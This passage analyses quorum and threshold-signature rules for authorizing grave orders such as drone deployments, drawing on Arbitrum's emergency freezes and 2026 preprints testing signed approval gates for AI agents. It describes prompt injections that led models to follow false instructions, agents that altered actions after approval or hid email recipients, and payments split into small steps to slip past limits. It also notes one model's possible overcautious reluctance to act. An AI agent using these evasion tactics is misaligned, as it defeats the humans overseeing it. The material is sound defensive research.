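On 20 April 2026 the council used its emergency power in a different way. Thieves had taken about $292 million from Kelp DAO, a separate project, and moved some of it to Arbitrum. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly changed the program that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum, so that it could send a transaction in the thief's name. It used this to move 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of the thief's reach, and then restored the old program. (The notice dates this to 11:26 p.m. on 21 April, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared 23 hours before that.)

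Most people who replied to the notice approved of the freeze, but several were uneasy about the power used to impose it. Robby Greenfield pointed out that the council could use the same technique to act as any address on the network. Others asked whether the authorities had requested the freeze, and called for published criteria for when the council may act and who may ask it to.

Their concern is reasonable. The constitution's example of an emergency is a flaw that threatens an Arbitrum chain, and the notice contains no indication that the thieves had exploited such a flaw. The council had extended its power from repairing software to seizing property. It used that power again on 30 October, on money from the Binance theft. The first freeze probably made the second easier to justify.

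Releasing the money takes much longer than freezing it. The proposal to release the Kelp ether, posted on the voting site Goverland, estimated that the process would take 49 days. Gerstein, in the forum thread *[Constitutional] AIP*, then served a restraining notice on behalf of people with unpaid court judgments against North Korea, whose hackers many blamed for the theft. The court eventually let the vote go ahead, on terms that kept the restraint in force.

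The vote on returning Binance's money was due to close on 4 December. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the transfer must then wait at least 18 more days. An Abu Dhabi court's injunction could delay it further, according to Coin Insider's *Arbitrum Vote Could Return Frozen Binance Hack Assets*. Still, a mistaken freeze does limited harm because the money can be returned, so a fast path for freezes is much easier to justify than one for orders to fire.

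### Calculating the wait

The time a quorum needs depends on how many holders must answer and how many could. Let m be the average time one holder takes to respond. Assume that the holders respond independently, and that someone who hasn't answered yet is always equally likely to answer in the next minute, however long they have been silent. (This makes the delays exponentially distributed.) With n holders, the first answer takes m/n on average. One fewer person is then left to answer, so the second takes another m/(n − 1), and so on:

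Average wait for k of n = m × the sum of 1/i, for i from n − k + 1 to n

If m is 10 minutes, the first of five answers takes 2 minutes, the second another 2.5 and the third another 3.3, so a 3-of-5 rule takes about 8 minutes. An average can hide a high risk of missing a deadline, so the table also gives the chance of having enough signatures in time:

| Rule | Average wait | Within 90 seconds | Within 10 minutes | Within 30 minutes |
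|---|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 10 minutes | 14% | 63% | 95% |
| 3-of-5 | 8 minutes | 2% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 9-of-12 | 13 minutes | Almost never | 30% | 99.8% |
| 5-of-5 | 23 minutes | Almost never | 10% | 77% |

The 3-of-5 rule is faster on average than requiring a single keyholder, because the two slowest people don't need to respond. But when only 90 seconds are available, a single keyholder is much more likely to respond in time.

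An average response time of ten minutes may be optimistic for people who read what they sign. In October 2025, Arbitrum's council took about 41 minutes to collect nine signatures and carry out the change, even though most members had already been called to a meeting when the text arrived. That fits an average response time of about 32 minutes per member, and at that speed a 3-of-5 rule would take 25 minutes.

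The formula also leaves out the minimum time needed to read an order. If nobody can responsibly sign in less than five minutes, every average wait in the table grows by five minutes and every entry in the 90-second column becomes zero.

### Which orders can wait

Air defence leaves the least time for approval. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres a minute, so defenders have two minutes if radar first detects it 30 kilometres away. Under a 3-of-5 rule with response times averaging ten minutes, approval would arrive in time in less than 5% of cases.

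Cyber defence can be nearly as urgent. Attackers emptied the Drift exchange in about 12 minutes, so a quorum that took 8 minutes would have helped only if someone had noticed the attack within the first 4. Letting software block suspicious transfers at once and asking officials whether to lift the block is more practical. But shutting down a national network should require signatures, even though waiting for them gives an attacker more time, because the shutdown itself could cut off hospitals and emergency services.

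Approval times for military strikes vary more. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, imagines a commander who has 90 seconds to approve a target recommended by AI, including 30 seconds for the legal adviser. The article also cites reports that Israeli personnel approved AI recommendations after about 20 seconds, though the Israeli military called the figures in those reports baseless.

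Even so, approval can often begin before the last 90 seconds of a strike. In the imagined case, analysts had studied the target for sixteen hours. Several officers could have reviewed it during that time and left one commander to confirm at the end that nothing had changed. The article itself suggests requiring a second person's approval for the riskier strikes recommended by AI, with a limit on the added delay.

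An order to send armed drones into the capital to control a crowd can almost always wait half an hour for signatures. The response to a real armed attack on the capital might not be able to wait that long. This is the hardest case for a signature rule, because a president planning a coup would also claim that the capital was under attack.

### When too few people have signed in time

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli argues that an autonomous weapon should pause before any high-stakes action and abort if authorization doesn't arrive within a fixed time. Otherwise, a fast machine can finish an action before the human supervising it can object. Under this rule, a drone could reposition itself or collect more data without approval, but would need a person's approval to strike near protected civilian buildings.

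The article does not cover an enemy who deliberately delays the approval. If a 3-of-5 rule aborts at the deadline, jamming three officials' connections disarms the whole drone force, just as detaining the officials would, and the enemy can choose when to do it. Oktenli warns against slowing machines to human speed because an adversary will not do the same. For defensive weapons, this is also an objection to the proposal.

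But carrying out the order by default would be worse for orders inside the country. Like a veto by objection, it would fail if the president cut the officials' telephone lines. Each default rewards someone for silencing the key holders:

| At the deadline | Who gains by silencing the holders | Where it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| The order lapses | An enemy who wants the weapons to stay idle | Armed deployments inside the country |
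| The order goes ahead | A leader who expects objections | Actions that are easy to reverse, such as blocking a transfer |
| Fewer signatures are enough | A leader who controls some of the holders | Few grave orders |
| Only actions approved in advance are allowed | Almost nobody, if the limits are narrow | Shooting down missiles |

Oktenli's default is right for drones over the capital. A government that fears jamming should give the officials several independent ways to send their signatures.

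### Lower thresholds and approval in advance

Lowering the threshold in an emergency saves less time than it might seem. If officials take ten minutes on average to respond, moving from 3-of-5 to 2-of-5 shortens the average wait from 7.8 minutes to 4.5. At the earlier illustrative 5% chance of misuse per key, it also raises the chance of wrongful authorization almost twentyfold, from 0.12% to 2.3%. Getting the same five officials to respond in just under six minutes on average would save as much time without this extra risk. It therefore makes sense to improve their phones, alarms and drills before reducing the number of signatures.

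A threshold that falls automatically has another weakness. Suppose the rule requires signatures from three of five officials but accepts two after half an hour. A president with only two allies among the five can wait, so the rule in effect requires only two signatures and a half-hour delay.

Approval in advance suits air defence better. Three of the five officials could sign an order on Monday that lets defensive drones shoot down unmanned aircraft within 20 kilometres of the capital until Sunday. A duty officer could then start the defence alone, or software could start it without waiting for anyone. The order should forbid firing at the ground, and interceptors that cannot hit people there would be safer still. The end date prevents anyone from saving the approval for later, as Drift's attackers did.

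Advance approval works badly for orders whose justification depends on the circumstances. Officials can decide in advance that an incoming missile is a legitimate target, but they cannot know whether next month's crowd outside parliament will be a protest or an armed assault. A general approval to "restore order" would let the president decide alone which it is.

An emergency path should also not allow reconfigurations. Arbitrum's lets nine members install any change immediately, because most of its emergencies are software flaws. If someone discovers a flaw in the drone gate, the emergency path could instead let a few officials suspend the drones until the ordinary quorum approves a repair. ENS DAO, which runs a naming service on Ethereum, limits its security council similarly. Four of the council's eight members can cancel a malicious proposal, but they cannot use that power to make proposals.

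### Who decides that there is an emergency

An easier approval rule for emergencies gives a leader a reason to declare one. South Korea's president declared martial law in 2024, and the Constitutional Court later found that no emergency had justified it. If the president alone could declare an emergency and thereby reduce the required signatures from three to two, two would in practice always be enough.

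Under the US National Emergencies Act, the president can declare an emergency alone, which makes many special powers available. Congress can end the emergency only by passing a measure that the president may veto. In 2019 Congress voted to end an emergency at the Mexican border, and President Trump vetoed the measure.

On Arbitrum, the nine people who use the emergency power also decide whether an emergency exists. This is safer than leaving the decision to one person, but a group that agrees on an action can still stretch the definition of an emergency to fit it. Critics of the April freeze feared roughly this.

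A judge who holds no key for the drones could instead decide whether an emergency exists. Two of five officials could then approve an emergency order, but only if the judge signs a statement that there is an emergency. If the judge and each official have a 5% chance of misusing their authority, adding this emergency path to the ordinary 3-of-5 rule raises the chance of wrongful authorization from 0.12% to only 0.22%. But waiting for one particular judge is slow. If everyone is contacted at once and takes ten minutes on average to respond, the emergency path takes about 11 minutes on average, longer than the ordinary rule.

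If any one of three on-call judges could sign, the emergency path would take just under 6 minutes. The chance of wrongful authorization would rise to 0.42%, because a plotter would need to win over only the most pliable of the three. The added risk is hard to justify for a saving of two minutes, since faster responses under the ordinary rule could save as much.

Instrument readings could trigger emergency approval in some cases. A gate might release interceptors when two separately operated radars both show an incoming missile. This is fast and hard for a president to influence, as long as the president's staff don't control both radars. No instrument can detect an insurrection this way, so the safest emergency path for armed deployments inside the country would keep the full number of signatures and shorten only the fixed delay before deployment.

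### Expiry and review

Approvals given in a hurry should expire quickly. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of the members and each later one needs 60%, so later extensions are harder to get. The six-hour limit suggested for South Korea could follow the same pattern, with three officials approving the first six hours, four approving the next day, and the legislature approving anything longer.

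The person who benefits from an emergency power should not be able to keep it by doing nothing. alextnetto.eth, in *[EP5.7] [Social] Security Council*, proposed a built-in end date for the power of ENS's council, after which anyone could trigger a function to remove that power.

Reviewing emergency approvals afterwards helps mainly against carelessness and modest abuses. Arbitrum's council members know they will have to explain themselves to token holders, who can vote them out. A president who uses drones to seize power may soon control the courts and investigators, and so has little reason to fear their report. Alerting outside monitors before the drones launch therefore matters more than later review, and emergency approvals should not be exempt from that alert.

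## Experiments with AI agents that need signed approval

In the cases so far, people or ordinary software prepared what the key holders signed. In the drone system, a language model would turn the president's words into a plan, and someone might mislead the model before any official saw it. Four preprints (papers released before peer review) from 2026 test signed approvals with AI agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, payment systems and robots. The experiments are small, and none involves officials or weapons.

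### A gate between a model and a robot

Chepuri and Srivastava tested AuthGuard-R, their design for robots with signed missions, on two fairly small models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. In each of 240 trials, the model received a task and an observation containing a false instruction that contradicted it. The observation took forms such as a printed note, text in a camera image or a transcript of speech. In half the trials, the false instruction followed a prepared script that became more insistent over up to three rounds. In the other half, a second copy of the model rewrote the instruction based on the first copy's response.

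| Model | Followed a prepared instruction | Followed a rewritten instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 trials | 12 of 60 trials |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 trials | 36 of 60 trials |

The models followed the false instruction 109 times, and the gate rejected all 109 actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted most of the prepared instructions but chose the wrong object in all ten trials designed to make it do so. A buyer who relied on the model's general resistance to manipulation would have missed this weakness.

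The gate only has to check whether the action fits a mission that is validly signed and still active, not whether a notice is persuasive. A separate gate checks physical safety. Since the design rules out these violations, the 109 rejections mainly show that the code worked as designed.

There is less evidence on how often the gate blocks legitimate actions. In a separate test, it let through all seven, but a gate that blocked a third of legitimate actions would still let through seven in a row about 6% of the time.

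In one early run, the gate accepted a robot's return to base that it should have rejected. The robot was supposed to return only when its battery was low, but the signed mission left this condition out. Adding the condition fixed the problem. Similarly, if officials agree that drones may fire only after someone attacks the parliament, but the structured order omits this condition, the gate will let the drones fire without an attack.

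### The proof for several approvers

AuthGuard-R requires more approvals as the risk rises. One operator can approve ordinary movement, movement in a restricted area also requires a supervisor's approval, and disabling a safety device can require approval from t of n authorities. The model cannot lower the requirement by describing an action more mildly, because the gate calculates the risk from the action itself.

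For the riskiest actions, at least t authorities must jointly produce a threshold signature on a hash of five things: the mission's identifier, the action, a summary of the robot's situation, an expiry time and a counter. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker who controls fewer than t authorities has only a negligible chance of getting an unauthorized action approved. Forging a new signature would require breaking the threshold scheme, and reusing an old one fails because the counter, expiry time or situation no longer matches.

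Including a summary of the situation is useful for the drone order. Officials might approve ten aircraft to watch a peaceful crowd, and their signatures would become invalid if the situation changed. But the summary must be fairly coarse, because the exact size of the crowd would change before the third official could sign.

The proof assumes that authorities store their keys securely and that attackers cannot get enough keys to meet the threshold by exploiting one weakness. The experiments tested only one handmade attempt to bypass the threshold and involved no human approvers. Chepuri and Srivastava say supervisors' response time may account for most of the delay and suggest measuring it separately from computing time.

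### What a threshold does to a model's behaviour

*Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* separates what a model tries to do from what the gate lets it do. In a typical task, a model handles a $100 expense claim. It receives a message that the claim has been approved, but it cannot see the official record, which may show otherwise. The model can request payment, ask for confirmation or do nothing.

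The experiments compared three rules. Under the first, one signer is enough. Under the second, called separation of duties, two designated signers must both approve. The third accepts any two of three. An attacker therefore needs to compromise one signer under the first rule and two under either of the others. The table gives the share of false claims on which each model requested the action:

| Rule and model | No signer compromised | One compromised | Two compromised |
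|---|---|---|---|
| One signer, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| One signer, Nemotron 3 Super | 50% | 67% | 73% |
| Separation of duties, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Separation of duties, Nemotron 3 Super | 50% | 63% | 70% |
| Two of three, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Two of three, Nemotron 3 Super | 40% | 47% | 73% |

Claude requested the action only when the attacker had enough signers to produce a valid approval. Nemotron requested it in 40% to 50% of cases even when no signer was compromised. In a separate test with invalid approvals, Nemotron and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick requested the action more than half the time, but the gate carried out none of the requests.

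Claude's 3% in the two-of-three row may only reflect reluctance to act, since Claude requested the action just 0.8% of the time under that rule when claims were true. The paper treats this low rate as a possible loss of usefulness and does not establish its cause. If officials signed a legitimate drone order and the model then declined to pass it on, the order would be wrongly blocked, and having a spare key holder would not prevent that.

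One remedy is for the model to finish its plan before anyone signs, so that the gate can send the approved commands without calling the model again. The model could then no longer refuse a clearly unlawful order after officials had signed it, so any training to refuse would have to take effect while the model drafts the plan.

The gate cannot stop an attacker who has enough signers. In a further check, every false claim led to the protected action when the attacker had enough signers, and none did when the attacker had too few. The check used only Llama; Claude and Nemotron had failed the pilot's behavioural requirements, partly because those requirements excluded cautious models. All the tasks were artificial, so the percentages do not predict how often working systems would fail.

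### Binding a signature to an exact action

A valid signature is useful only if the machine performs the action the signer approved. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, examined ten software toolkits for building AI agents. Of the eight approval mechanisms in which they could test this, four allowed someone to change the agent's action after a person had approved it.

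Their own prototype prevents this in four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action to a gateway on a separate computer.
2. The gateway writes the action in a fixed format, including every recipient, amount and file, and calculates its hash.
3. The approver sees the action on a phone, which signs a message containing the hash.
4. The gateway carries out its stored copy, once, and ignores any altered version the agent sends later.

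In simulations, changing the action after approval always succeeded when the approval covered only a session, but never when the signature covered the exact action. For the drones, the gate should likewise keep the text that officials signed and generate flight commands from that copy, because the model might produce a different plan if queried again.

Binding each signature to an exact instruction would not have prevented the Bybit theft, because the signers approved an exact instruction without understanding it. Signers also need a display that reliably shows what they are approving.

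### Showing the approver what will happen

Kodathala and colleagues tested two displays on 15 language models acting as approvers. One showed the agent's own description of the action. The other was a "trusted card" that the gateway generated from the action itself. The tests used 23 attacks and 11 near misses, which were harmless requests that looked somewhat suspicious.

In one case, a user asked an agent to email a report to the user's boss, and the agent secretly added another recipient. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description, which mentioned only the boss, but all 15 refused when they saw the card, which listed both recipients.

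The models caught 30% of all attacks from descriptions and 98% from cards. They refused none of the harmless requests when they saw the description, but 16% when they saw the card. The experiment itself caused most of those refusals, because the card showed placeholder text where a real report would have been and the models objected to sending it. Without these refusals, the figure would have been about 2%. An official's display should therefore show the full order as it will appear in use, with no codes or unfinished fields.

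The card worked less well when the altered detail was visible but plausible, and the models caught 88% of these attacks. A drone order might show the correct coordinates of the parliament building without any official recognizing them, so the display should also show the location by name on a map. The map must come from a source that the drafting model cannot edit.

Using a second device, such as a phone, made no measurable difference compared with using a trusted display on the agent's own computer. A second device would help if an attacker could alter that display, but the experiments didn't test this.

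The models also knew what the user wanted and could compare it with the proposed action, an advantage that officials would lack. If a president wants to seize parliament, an accurate display will show an order that matches the president's wishes. Trusted displays protect officials from a deceptive model or intermediary, but officials still need independent information about whether the order is justified.

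### Approving by habit

Even a clear display fails if nobody reads it. Research on computer security warnings has found that people pay less attention to a warning the more often they see it. Kodathala and colleagues simulated approvers with various weaknesses rather than testing people.

In one simulation, a compromised agent kept sending requests to get someone to approve a harmful one. It always succeeded when requests were unlimited, and succeeded 45% to 60% of the time when the gateway limited requests and locked out agents after three refusals. These figures depend on assumptions about how often people miss details, so they are better for comparing rules than for predicting failures.

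Another simulation gave an approver a 30% chance of approving without reading. If five officials each behaved that way independently and otherwise caught every illegitimate order, a 3-of-5 rule would let an illegitimate order through 16% of the time. A president who could try ten times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. If the chance of signing without reading fell to 10%, these figures would drop to 0.9% and 8%. Modest improvements in attention help a lot because three officials have to be careless at once. But officials who have all just spent a week signing exercises are likely to become careless together, and then the quorum gives less protection than this calculation suggests.

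The gate could show each official how many similar orders the group has refused that month and require a written explanation of what has changed. Locking out a president after three refusals would be too crude, since a real attack might come after the third.

Standing approvals make carelessness more dangerous because one approval also covers later actions. When Kodathala and colleagues let the careless simulated approver permit similar actions in future, the success rate of one attack rose from 30% to 70%. An advance approval for a week of air defence should therefore receive more scrutiny than approval of a single order.

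The monthly drills that reveal lost keys could also get officials used to signing without reading, so some drills should include an order they ought to refuse. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. An auditor could register the drill order's one-time number with the gate beforehand, so the gate would reject the order even with all five signatures. Other drills should use legitimate orders, or officials might learn to refuse everything unusual.

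### Quorums made of AI evaluators

AI evaluators don't get tired, and some agents already send their approval requests to another model instead of a person. But several models can make the same mistake. In the email case, requiring approval from all 15 models would still have let the email go to the hidden recipient, because the same description misled them all.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) measured such errors in an AI quorum for cloud computing. The artificial test cases included safe changes as well as dangerous ones, such as deleting the only usable backup of a database. Quorums had two, four or seven evaluators, depending on the risk. In the mixed version, different models played specialist roles such as security auditor, and some roles had a veto.

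| Who checked the change | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes refused |
|---|---|---|
| The AI that had proposed it | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several copies of one model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Different models in specialist roles | 0.3% | 3.1% |

Copies of one model gave no clear improvement over a single evaluator. To see why, let q be the chance that one evaluator approves an unsafe change, and ρ the correlation between two evaluators' errors, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. If both must approve:

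Chance that both are wrong = q² + ρ × q × (1 − q)

If each evaluator's failure rate q is 20%, two evaluators with unrelated errors both fail 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, they both fail 12% of the time. With a correlation of 1, they always fail together, so the second adds no protection.

However, the comparison probably overstates the value of using different models, because the copies all used a small, fast model while the mixed quorum could draw on two frontier models. When He and Yu simulated fully correlated errors, the mixed quorum still approved 8.4% of unsafe changes, compared with 21.0% for the copies. Independent errors cannot explain that difference, so it must come from stronger models, specialist roles or vetoes. The specialist roles seem to matter a great deal, because the mixed quorum's failure rate rose to 14.8% when its evaluators had generic roles.

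The mixed quorum took a median of 4.12 seconds on each of the riskiest changes and cost about two cents per change. A government that struggles to reach three officials within 90 seconds would find this attractive. But He and Yu designed both the system and the test, and the test cases do not resemble a constitutional crisis.

### Officials with similar AI assistants

A quorum of people can have the same weaknesses as a quorum of AIs if its members all rely on similar assistants. Suppose five officials each ask an AI assistant whether to sign an illegitimate order, and each assistant has a 10% chance of wrongly recommending it. Officials sign 80% of the time when their assistant recommends it and 5% of the time when it doesn't. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the order goes through 9.5% of the time if the assistants all fail together, compared with 1.6% if they fail independently. Real assistants would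 probably fall in between, since even models from different companies learn from much of the same material.

Earlier signatures may also influence the assistants. In *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, a message with authenticated, delegated authority made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose the action when claims were false, with similar increases when they were true. The models could not have told the difference, because they saw the same text in both cases. An assistant that sees two ministers' signatures may similarly become more willing to recommend a third. The gate could avoid this by hiding each signature until the other officials have decided, although ministers could still tell one another whether they had signed.

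Giving the assistants different jobs would help. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes evaluators that check the same record for different problems, such as breaches of policy, outdated information or harmful effects in a simulation. One official's assistant could check the order against the law, while another compared its claims with reports from hospitals and local police. The president's office should not choose or update these assistants. An update that made all five less likely to flag problems could help the president as much as replacing a key holder, so it should need the same approval as a reconfiguration.

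An assistant that signs for its official is much more dangerous than one that only advises. If all five officials shared the same model, anything that fooled it would produce five valid signatures within seconds. Microsoft's published approval design for AI agents, which Kodathala and colleagues tested, does not accept a language model's output in place of a required human approval. The drone gate should follow this rule, although it would still be unable to detect an official who signs whatever the assistant recommends.

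Assistants should not have automatic vetoes either. If five assistants each independently refused 2% of legitimate orders, and any one of them could block an order, about 10% of legitimate orders would fail. If each refused 16%, 58% would fail. A warning that the official has to read before signing would keep much of the benefit of a veto without automatically blocking legitimate orders.

### Splitting a grave order into small steps

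Even careful officials can refuse only the orders that the gateway sends them. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, an agent could make a large payment without approval by splitting it into smaller ones, each below the limit. This always worked when the gateway checked each payment separately, but never when it kept a running total. Their default rule requires fresh approval once a user's actions number more than five or total more than $200 within ten minutes.

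Suppose a duty officer may send up to ten armed drones over the capital for routine patrols, and a larger deployment needs three of five signatures. A president who wants sixty drones there can have the officer give six orders for ten. Each one is within the rule, so no official receives anything to sign. How well a cumulative limit prevents this depends on what the gate counts:

| What the gate limits to ten | How many drones can gather without signatures |
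|---|---|
| Drones in each order | Sixty, in six orders |
| Drones sent per calendar day | Twenty within minutes around midnight, and sixty by the sixth day |
| Drones sent in any 24 hours | Ten a day, and sixty by the sixth day |
| Armed drones over the capital at any time | Ten |

The first three limits fail because drones can stay after their order stops counting toward the limit. The table assumes that drones can stay for several days or that replacements don't count. The last limit is the best, provided that the gate adds up orders from every officer and unit. If six commanders each had a separate allowance of ten, the president could still assemble all sixty drones at once.

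A president could also divide the order into different kinds of action. One order might move sixty unarmed drones to a depot in the capital for maintenance, and another might load their weapons for an exercise. Neither order deploys an armed drone over the city, but together they leave sixty ready to launch. The gate should therefore check what situation an order would create, and require signatures if more than ten armed drones could reach the city within, say, half an hour. The gate needs reliable information about where the drones are and whether they are armed, because a false report could make even a correct check give the wrong answer. Chepuri and Srivastava's guarantees depend on similar information about the robot.

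Strict cumulative limits will sometimes delay harmless orders. Two patrols of six drones each, guarding different buildings, would together exceed the limit, so the second would have to wait for signatures. An order that pushes the total over the limit should trigger a request for approval instead of failing, and the officials' displays should show the new total as well as the number being added. Otherwise, three officials might approve ten more drones without realizing that fifty are already deployed.

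Changes to the list of key holders need a cumulative limit too. A president could replace one official a year, each time with a plausible reason, and every loyal appointee would make the next replacement easier to approve. The gate could count replacements over several years and require signatures from a separate panel before the third one takes effect.
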